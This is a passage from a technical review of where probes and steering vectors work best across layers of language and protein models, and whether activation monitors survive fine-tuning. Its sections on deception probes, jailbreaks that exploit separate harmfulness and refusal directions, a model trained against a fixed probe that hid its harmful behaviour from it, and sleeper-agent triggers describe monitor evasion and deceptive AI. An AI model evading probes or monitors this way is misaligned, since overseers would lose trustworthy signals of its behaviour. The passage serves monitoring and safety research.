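Training data can change the chosen layer substantially within a single model. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared linear probes for lies and deception that differ mainly in their training data. In Llama-3.3-70B, these probes read layers ranging from 18 to 36 (23 to 45% depth), a range of 18 layers. For deception, layer 22 is only 8 layers from the layer 30 that a uniform stretch predicts, and both are well within that range. For high stakes,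 the difference between layers 31 and 50 is 19 layers, which is larger than the whole range, so it is better evidence of a real shift. Running one procedure on both models, as Bajwa and Poesio propose, would remove most of these doubts.

### Two peaks in a larger Llama

The shape of the profile can change with size too. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, compared Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) with Llama-3.3-70B. The experiments tested which properties of very short texts a classifier could read at each layer. The simplest property was a feature of a single object, such as whether an apple is edible. The next level was a relation between two items, such as whether a church and an organ are related, or whether an animal would eat a particular food. The most complex property was whether an analogy is valid, as in "Like a seed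 and a tree, an egg and a chicken". In the hardest version, the invalid analogies swapped only the last two words, so the classifier had to compare the two halves.

In the smaller model, the three kinds of property peaked in order of complexity:

| Property | Peak in Llama-3.2-3B | Peaks in Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of one object | Layers 2–7 (7–25%) | Not a clear double peak |
| Relation between two items | Layers 8–12 (29–43%) | Layers 12–16 (15–20%) and 25–33 (31–41%) |
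| Analogy between two pairs | Layers 10–15 (36–54%) | Layers 12–16 (15–20%) and 25–33 (31–41%) |

In the larger model, relations and analogies each had two peaks. For relations, the later peak was at about the same relative depth as the small model's peak, but the earlier one was closer to the small model's peak in absolute layer number.

Bogdan also placed about 100 words of filler after the target text and tested whether the last word's activations still contained the relation. In the larger model, this information increased during the dip and was most readable around layers 33 to 35 (41 to 44%). The model may first analyse a phrase by itself, then gather information from the whole context to update that analysis, though Bogdan calls such interpretations speculative.

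The two peaks are clearest in what the attention and feed-forward steps add to the residual stream, so the dip matters most for a probe that reads a single step's output. In the second half of the larger model, attention outputs alternated from one layer to the next between containing a lot of this information and containing little, and the layers that contained a lot were mostly the same in every experiment. Moving a probe that reads these outputs by one layer could change its accuracy substantially.

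Two models are too few to attribute the double peak to size with confidence. The 70-billion-parameter model had been trained to follow instructions, and some datasets were small, with 60 word pairs for relatedness and 50 original analogies. Still, the result shows that a profile measured in a small model may lack features that matter in a large one.

### Weak late layers in language models

Another change with size concerns how much the late layers do. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama-3.1-70B at a time while the model processed mathematics problems. They measured how much this changed what each later layer adds to the stream:

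change at layer l = ‖Δ_l − Δ′_l‖ / ‖Δ_l‖

Here Δ_l is layer l's contribution in a normal run and Δ′_l its contribution after the skip. In one version of the test, they skipped the layer only for tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect only on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Nearly all layers mattered for the token the model was about to produce. The second half therefore seems to refine the next prediction without computing much that later tokens reuse.

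Csordás and colleagues replaced a token's vector at a given layer of Llama-3.1-8B with an uninformative average. For an arithmetic problem, this affected the answer only if they did it before about the middle of the network. If this holds more widely, adding a steering vector to a user's message in the second half of the network would have little effect on the reply. This fits Bajwa and Poesio's finding that early layers were best for steering a transcript.

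The model also did not use more of its depth for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more steps. This is some evidence against the idea that more complex safety concepts need later layers, but the experiment measured which layers affect later tokens, not where a probe can read a concept.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, removed single layers from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-13B and tested the models on a broad set of exam questions. Removing a layer after about the 18th usually lowered scores only slightly. They report that the number of these dispensable layers increases with model size. But larger models have more layers, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a larger share. The three models also come from different families, so size isn't the only difference between them.

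Sun and colleagues attribute the weak late layers to where these models normalise their vectors. In most current language models, each step normalises its input and then adds its output to the stream, which keeps growing. If every layer added an unrelated vector of length 1, the stream would have a length of about √l after l layers, so the contribution of layer 4 would be half as long as the stream, and that of layer 80 only 11%. BERT normalises after adding, and removing its late layers did more damage than removing early ones. Sun and colleagues also trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalise, and found the same contrast.

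Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because steady growth of the residual stream would make the layers' relative contributions decline gradually. In Llama-3.1-70B, they were fairly constant in the first half and then dropped sharply near the middle. The remedy proposed by Sun and colleagues divides each layer's normalised input by √l, and they report that late layers then contribute more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested this remedy and found no such improvement, but found that models which start shallow and gain layers during training use their later layers more. A model trained this way could have a different profile from a conventional one of the same size.

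### Weak late layers in protein models

Language models alone can't show whether autoregressive training causes weak late layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 protein models from seven families, covering masked, autoregressive and diffusion training. A diffusion model learns to restore a corrupted sequence over several steps.

Siji and colleagues adapted the layer-skipping test of Csordás and colleagues. For autoregressive models, they skipped a layer for the earlier part of a sequence and measured the effect on the rest, as in the original test. The other models have no fixed left-to-right order, so they hid 15% of the residues, skipped the layer at randomly chosen positions, and measured the effect on the hidden residues at the other positions. They used 40 proteins and recorded the largest effect for each pair of layers.

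| Family | Training | Parameters | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Masked | 8 million to 15 billion | Weak, more clearly so with scale |
| DPLM | Diffusion | 150 million to 3 billion | Weak, more clearly so with scale |
| DPLM2 | Diffusion, with protein structure | 150 million to 3 billion | Similar to DPLM |
| Profluent-E1 | Masked, with related proteins as context | 150 to 600 million | Weak |
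| ProGen2 | Autoregressive | Up to 6.4 billion | Weak, more clearly so with scale |
| ProGen3 | Autoregressive, mixture of experts | 112 million to 3 billion | Weak, no clearer with scale |
| ESM3 | Masked, with structure and function | 1.4 billion | Somewhat weak, but early layers weaker |

In ESM-2, the weak late layers were visible at 35 million parameters and clear from 150 million. At 15 billion, skipping a large fraction of the layers in the second half had little effect on later computation, and these layers had very similar representations. The masked and diffusion models also had a weak region among their early layers, which Siji and colleagues suggest may refine each residue's features before the model combines them across positions.

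They then applied a version of the logit lens with a trained adapter for each layer. The most likely amino acid often stopped changing well before the last layer, while the probabilities kept moving towards their final values, so the late layers mostly adjusted the model's confidence.

Siji and colleagues used each layer's output to predict the effects of mutations in 217 laboratory datasets. In small ESM-2 models, predictions improved fairly steadily with depth. In ESM-2 models with 650 million parameters or more, predictions were strong by the middle layers and improved little near the end. In the two largest ProGen2 models, performance hardly changed after the halfway point. In Profluent-E1 models of every size, most of the improvement came in the first 60% of the network.

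Unlike in the other families, the weak layers in ESM3 come early. Skipping layers in its first half had little effect, and its mutation predictions barely improved over the first 60% of the network. Siji and colleagues compared its vectors for a protein's sequence with its vectors for the same protein's structure. The two were very similar in the first 60% of layers and then diverged, so the early layers may mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form. But DPLM2 also accepts structure as input and resembles the other families, so accepting structure doesn't always produce this profile. Outside researchers can't test how ESM3's pattern changes with scale because only its smallest version is public.

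ProGen3 has the usual weak late layers, but this pattern did not become more pronounced as the model grew. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward parts. Siji and colleagues think that this sparsity may help the model use its depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) supports the idea for language models. In its controlled experiments, models with 12 to 32 layers used their layers less effectively as depth increased, and sparsity reduced the problem. ProGen3 and ProGen2 differ in training data as well as design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

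The weak region grows with model size, which is another reason to doubt that abstractions appear at a fixed relative depth. At 60% depth, a small ESM-2 model is still improving its predictions, while a large one has already made most of its improvement. A weak layer may still be a good one to probe, because it adds little that other positions use, and a property that formed earlier can remain readable there. But the layer may also change the vector at its own position, and the last layers of ESM-2 do make related proteins less likely to be nearest neighbours.

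### Steering methods across families

Some steering methods fail in a new model no matter which layer the operator chooses. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The original studies had used only a handful of models.

DoLa is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the next-word probabilities at the last layer with those that the logit lens gives at an earlier one, and favours words whose probability has risen between the two. This assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually in later layers. On a test of truthfulness, DoLa raised accuracy from 26 to 32% in the first Llama 7B and from 23 to 26% in Pythia-6.9B. It made no difference in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B, and it lowered accuracy from 44 to 39% in Qwen2-72B. Other layers and settings gave similar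 results. In the models for which Da Silva and colleagues plot the probabilities, those of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer, so an earlier layer provided little useful contrast.

The other two methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. After five examples of countries and their capitals, a model can usually name the next capital. A task vector is the activation at one layer after such examples, and the operator puts it in place of the activation at the same layer in a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the operator adds it to the stream with a strength λ:

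h_l → h_l + λv

Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer and 11 tasks, and compared the result with the accuracy the model reached from five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task recovered a given share of that accuracy at the best layer:

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
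| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Task vectors often worked well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so it would be risky to reuse a layer number from another model. Task vectors seem to work better in larger models, and they worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

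Depth is only one possible reason for these failures. Function vectors are also based on the assumption that a few attention heads are responsible for a task, but in Mistral-7B-v0.3 the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, more than a tenth of the total. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layer counts, head counts, vector sizes and other design choices, and found no pattern that predicts which models a method will work on. They did not test steering for sycophancy, deception or refusal, so the failure rates for those could be quite different.

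### Beyond 70 billion parameters

Published sweeps for safety-relevant concepts stop at about 70 billion parameters. Von Klinski and colleagues, McKenzie and colleagues and Apollo Research all used Llama-3.3-70B as their largest model. The broader comparisons by Wolfram and Schein and by Csordás and colleagues also stop at about that size. Bogdan named the 405-billion-parameter Llama as a next step but did not test it. Acevedo and colleagues swept the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but for translation, which is not safety-relevant.

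The papers on probes in Claude and Gemini don't report depth profiles for these models, and outside researchers can't measure the profiles because they have no access to the models' activations.

Extrapolating from Llama would be uncertain even if size were the only difference, because going from 8 to 70 billion parameters may have moved the best layer for high stakes by almost a quarter of the network's depth. Many of the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3, are also mixtures of experts, and the ProGen3 results suggest that the late layers of such models may not weaken with scale in the same way.

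## Does the profile survive fine-tuning and safety training?

After pretraining a language model on general text, developers usually fine-tune it before release, training it further on a narrower set of examples so that it follows instructions, reasons at length or refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a layer that suited a probe or steering vector beforehand may not suit it afterwards. The effect can be large. In a protein model that Joeres and colleagues fine-tuned, scores had peaked at intermediate layers before fine-tuning but then rose almost steadily to the last layer.

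### How much each layer changes

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured the change in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa ran the same 290 texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, averaged the token vectors of each text, and compared the averages at seven depths. Let X be the matrix of vectors at one depth before fine-tuning and Y the matrix afterwards, both centred and scaled to the same overall size. The change is

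Δ = ‖X − Y R*‖

where R* is the rotation (or reflection) that brings Y closest to X. Δ is 0 if fine-tuning only rotated the vectors, and √2 if the two sets are essentially unrelated. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven values, so a positive slope means that the change grows towards the output.

The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. The last layer's share of the change depended mainly on the model. By a second measure of change, the last layer accounted for 41% of the total across the seven depths in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160M and 98% in GPT-2 medium.

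The slope also depended on how far the new objective was from pretraining. Billa measured this distance by running the same texts under both objectives and comparing the gradients at the last layer, which are the signals that training sends back through the network. In GPT-2, continuing with the pretraining objective, which has a distance of zero, gave a slope of 0.47. The most distant objective, SimCSE, gave 0.87. It trains a model to produce matching vectors for two versions of a text and different vectors for different texts. The relationship is loose, since filling in missing stretches of text was further from pretraining than next-token prediction, GPT-2's original objective, but gave a lower slope of 0.42. Distance and slope were positively correlated in eight of nine models, but each correlation comes from only four or five objectives.

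Larger updates alone might explain why late layers change more. Billa tested this by rescaling the updates so that every layer's weights changed by the same proportion. In small transformers where the feed-forward step follows the attention step, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases. In those where the two steps run in parallel, it stayed clearly positive in only 2 of 8. At about 1.3 billion parameters, one model of each design kept a positive slope for next-token prediction. Update size therefore explains only part of the pattern.

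Billa did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the methods developers mostly use to make a model safe, so the results don't establish that a probe in the middle of the network would still work after them. Supervised instruction tuning trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, so it may be close to pretraining and spread its changes more evenly over the layers. A probe can also fail if the activations rotate, because it reads one fixed direction, and Δ does not measure rotations.

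The amount of change also depends on the kind of training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared activations on the same prompts before and after further training. In models trained with reinforcement learning alone, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations was at least 0.9998. In distilled models, which learn from text written by a stronger model, it was between 0.79 and 0.96.

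### Does the best layer move?

To study fine-tuning on chains of thought (step-by-step worked solutions), Skean and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-Math, which had this fine-tuning and extra pretraining on mathematics. Prompt entropy was higher in the mathematics model, meaning that the tokens of a text kept more distinct vectors, and it varied less between examples. They conclude that chain-of-thought training encourages a model to preserve more context. However, they plotted entropy against text length, not depth, so the comparison doesn't show whether the best layer moved. The extra pretraining could also explain the difference.

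In a layer-by-layer comparison, two versions of Llama-3-8B adapted to produce text embeddings were both less sensitive to small errors in the text than the original, but prompt entropy rose in one and fell in the other. Fine-tuning therefore has no single effect on the entropy profile. The adapted versions can also use the words after a token, which the original can't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

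Pretraining shows more clearly how a profile settles, because some developers publish many intermediate checkpoints. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model. In one set of sentence pairs, the two sentences differed in a single morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" against "greeted". In a harder set, the moral difference depended on context. For example, giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger is kinder than giving it to a wealthy one, although neither "hungry" nor "wealthy" is a moral word by itself.

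Mean probe accuracy across the layers reached 70% after 1,000 steps for the loaded words and after about 5,000 steps for the harder pairs. Once the harder distinction became readable, it stayed most readable at layers 8 to 10 (50 to 63% depth) for the rest of the 36,000 steps. In the final model, trained on almost 30 times as much text, the best layer was 7 (44% depth). A probe trained on three kinds of harder pair was right 85% of the time on a fourth kind, compared with 60% for a classifier that only counted words, so the probe wasn't just recognising particular words.

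A shift of one to three layers could be noise. In the 32-layer OLMo-3 7B, the best layer for the loaded words appeared to jump from layer 19 to layer 10 between two late checkpoints. But accuracy was close to 100% at many layers, so the single best layer meant little, as in Wilam's experiments. Comparing the range of high-accuracy layers before and after fine-tuning is therefore a better way to look for movement.

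Accuracy can also stay the same while the representation becomes less robust. For each layer, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded the critical noise,

σ* = the smallest σ at which the accuracy of the probe on h_l + ε falls below 60%

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In one experiment, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of OLMo-2 1B on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on non-moral prose by Darwin. The best layer's accuracy was 74 to 75% in all three. After correcting for the size of the activations, the average critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements, 1.75 for the stories and 1.87 for Darwin. The confidence interval for the difference between statements and stories only just excluded zero. The experiment also started from the checkpoint at step 1,000, so the effect on a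 finished model could be different.

*Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different layer becomes most sensitive to perturbation after safety training meant to make a model more robust.

### Training that ties harmfulness to refusal

Safety training can also change how two concepts relate to each other at particular layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are nearly perpendicular at layer 27, which allows some jailbreaks to weaken one signal without the other. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the model to activate both directions together. For a harmful prompt, the loss at each selected layer is

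L = max(0, m − cos(h_request, v_harm)) + max(0, m − cos(h_format, v_refusal))

where h_request is the activation at the last token of the request, h_format is the activation at the formatting token after it, and m is the target similarity. The loss is zero only when both signals are strong enough. For harmless prompts, a matching loss penalises either signal, and similar losses apply to the model's replies. Chua and colleagues chose the layers where the two concepts were most separate but each concept had similar directions in the prompt and the reply.

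The training loss covered layers 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama (78 to 88% depth) and layers 21 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (75 to 86%). After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more similar at and after these layers, but hardly more similar at earlier ones. Chua and colleagues attribute this to gradients not reaching layers the loss doesn't cover. That is doubtful, since a loss at layer 27 normally changes earlier layers too. The earlier layers may have changed without changing the angle between the two directions.

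The average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen. Disguising a request as computer code still worked 29% of the time in Llama, down from 35%. Further fine-tuning on only about 160 harmful examples broke the protection.

This training closes the gap between harmfulness and refusal at layer 27, so a monitor that relied on that gap would have to change. The directions also drifted, so Chua and colleagues had to recompute them every 200 training steps, blending 30% of each new direction with 70% of the old one.

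### Old probes in new models

Few studies have tested whether a probe made before fine-tuning works afterwards, and the two most direct ones disagree. Tsatsos took four base models, which had been through pretraining only, and trained probes to separate unsafe requests from safe ones in a test set called XSTest. Many of its safe requests contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?". The layers chosen were typically between 56 and 85% of the way through the network. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged and at the same layer, to a distilled model and an instruction-tuned chat model made from the same base. The table compares it with a new probe trained on each successor at that layer:

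| Base model | AUROC on the base | Distilled, old probe | Distilled, new probe | Chat, old probe | Chat, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes lost at most 0.011 and often gained. New probes outperformed them by 0.006 to 0.033. On a different set of requests, the old probes ranged from a loss of 0.015 to a gain of 0.053.

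The old probes still worked even though the mean-difference direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In the distilled models, directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts. If both classes formed round clouds of equal size and rotation by an angle θ were the only problem, an old probe would separate them cos θ times as well as a new one. This predicts 82 to 86% for the distilled models, but the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation. Part of the rotation may therefore be in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

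AUROC can stay stable even when the same threshold produces more false positives. The probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the second set, and 38 to 68% when the same probes and threshold were applied to the distilled models.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much more damage. Duan trained probes on the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, then tested them after 12 kinds of update. Some updates quantized the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The LoRA runs trained the models in general instruction following, safe refusals or the removal of personal information.

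Quantization was almost harmless, with a median loss of 0.002 to 0.006 AUROC. LoRA caused a median loss of about 0.04, and 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05. LoRA on a quantized model was worst, with a median loss of 0.057. The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. These results cover all updates, a third of which were quantization:

| Target of the probe | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Median change in share caught at 1% false alarms |
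|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | −11.7 points |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | −6.7 points |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | −3.3 points |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Duan's probe for requests that should be refused used XSTest, as Tsatsos did, and also held up well. Duan's other probes suggest that this result doesn't extend to every concept. The methods also differ, since Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens at a layer chosen for its accuracy, while Duan read a single token at fixed layers, some of them early.

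LoRA damaged probes at most depths, and LoRA on a quantized model damaged them most around the middle layers. Billa found that layers near the output change most. These results may be compatible, because a rotation in the middle layers would damage a probe but not show up in Billa's measure, and Tsatsos found rotation at every layer.

Fine-tuning usually moved the information without destroying it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost performance. Realigning the new activations, which requires no labels, was enough in all 111 cases that needed a repair.

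Neither study chose a new layer after the update, so there is no good comparison of an old probe at its old layer with a new probe at a newly chosen one. New probes scored high at the old layers, which suggests that the old layer often remains usable, but another layer might have become better.

Whether old probes still work also affects research on what fine-tuning does. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits truth probes at layers at least 40% of the way through an unmodified model, then applies them to fine-tuned checkpoints to measure changes in the model's beliefs. A changed score may mean that the belief changed or that the probe stopped working.

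### When a probe becomes part of the training

A developer might train a model to lower a probe's score, hoping that this will make it safer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on harmfulness and dishonesty. The researchers generate replies, score every token with the probe, and penalise the model by

L = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h_t))

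where z is the probe's score and a positive value means harmful or dishonest. The loss reaches zero when every score is −1 or lower.

When the probe stayed fixed during training, the model learned to move its activations to the safe side of the boundary but largely kept its harmful behaviour, so the probe would wrongly indicate success. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmfulness fell substantially. Before this training, a version of Llama-3-8B without its refusal mechanism wrote instructions for making a bomb. Afterwards, it interpreted "bomb" as a word for delicious food and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

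In both cases, a newly fitted probe could still detect the property about as well as in the original model. This is encouraging for monitoring, but fitting the new probe requires data independently labelled for the behaviour. For harmfulness, the training also used only one layer, so the experiment shows little about whether the best layer changes.

### Models fine-tuned into broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls this emergent misalignment if the fine-tuning increases misaligned behaviour on prompts outside its subject, the bad content is also outside that subject, and the change is not just a loss of ability. Emergent misalignment would be a demanding test for a monitor because the developer may not know that anything has gone wrong.

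There seem to be no published before-and-after scores for a deception or harmfulness probe carried into such a model. The closest results use probes and vectors made after fine-tuning. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a mean-difference probe at the last layer distinguished a model fine-tuned on insecure code from one fine-tuned on secure code with 99.6% accuracy. Such a probe detects the effect of a known kind of fine-tuning, which is easier than detecting an unexpected one.

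One proposed check applies to any model fine-tuned on outside data. The developer runs the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, subtracts the earlier average activation from the later one, and removes the resulting direction from the fine-tuned model's activations as it runs. If this reduces the misbehaviour and removing random directions does not, the fine-tuning has probably created a concentrated representation of the misbehaviour.

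Tsatsos describes 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Directions that detected the trigger in one model also worked in models with different hidden goals, but only if the models shared a base model. Sharing a base model therefore seems to help a probe transfer even when the behaviour differs.

### Steering vectors after fine-tuning

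Steering vectors may be more vulnerable to rotation than probes. If a concept's direction rotates by 30 degrees, a steering vector made before the rotation still has 87% of its length (cos 30°) along the new direction, but it also pushes activations sideways by half its length (sin 30°). A probe isn't affected if activations hardly vary in that sideways direction, but the steering vector still pushes them along it, and later layers may respond in unintended ways.

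The available numbers show a larger loss, though for mathematics and not for a safety-relevant concept. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for all layers of a model to improve its mathematical reasoning, then moved them to other models of the same family. Vectors from instruction-tuned models achieved 28%, 36% and 38% of the gain that the three corresponding base models got from their own vectors. Vectors from models specialised in mathematics achieved 32% and 74%. These figures are for moving vectors back to the base model, but a developer who updates a model needs to know how well vectors transfer from the old version to the new one. The vectors also stayed at their original layers, so searching for better layers might have recovered some of the loss.

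*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also transfers activation changes from the fine-tuned model to the base model. It averages the difference between the two models' activations on identical prompts and adds it to the base model at the same layers. This can reproduce the broad misbehaviour without changing any weights, so at least some of what fine-tuning adds has the same effect in the base model at the same depth.

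### What to re-measure after each training run

Suppose a developer monitors sycophancy with a probe at layer 19 of a 32-layer model and then fine-tunes the model. A useful check would compare the old probe at layer 19, a new probe at layer 19, and new probes at about ten depths across the network, all on the same labelled test set.

- If the old probe does about as well as the best new one, the developer can keep it but should still set the threshold again.
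- If a new probe at layer 19 does clearly better than the old one, the direction has moved, and refitting or realigning the probe should be enough.
- If probes at other layers clearly outperform the new probe at layer 19, the depth profile has changed and the monitor should move.
- If every probe does badly, the concept may have become harder to read, or the test data may no longer suit the model.

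Some of the test replies should come from the updated model, since its sycophantic replies may differ from the old model's. AUROC alone is not enough for this comparison, as Duan's high-stakes probes show. The developer should also measure the share of cases caught at a 1% false alarm rate, and how often harmless requests that sound dangerous trigger false alarms.

For a steering vector, the developer should recompute the direction and test the old and new versions at a few layers around the original one, measuring the effect on whole replies, text coherence and refusal rate. After quantization alone, testing the old probe and its threshold is often enough. After any training that used the probe's score, that score is no longer evidence that the model has improved, so the developer needs new probes and a separate test of the model's behaviour.
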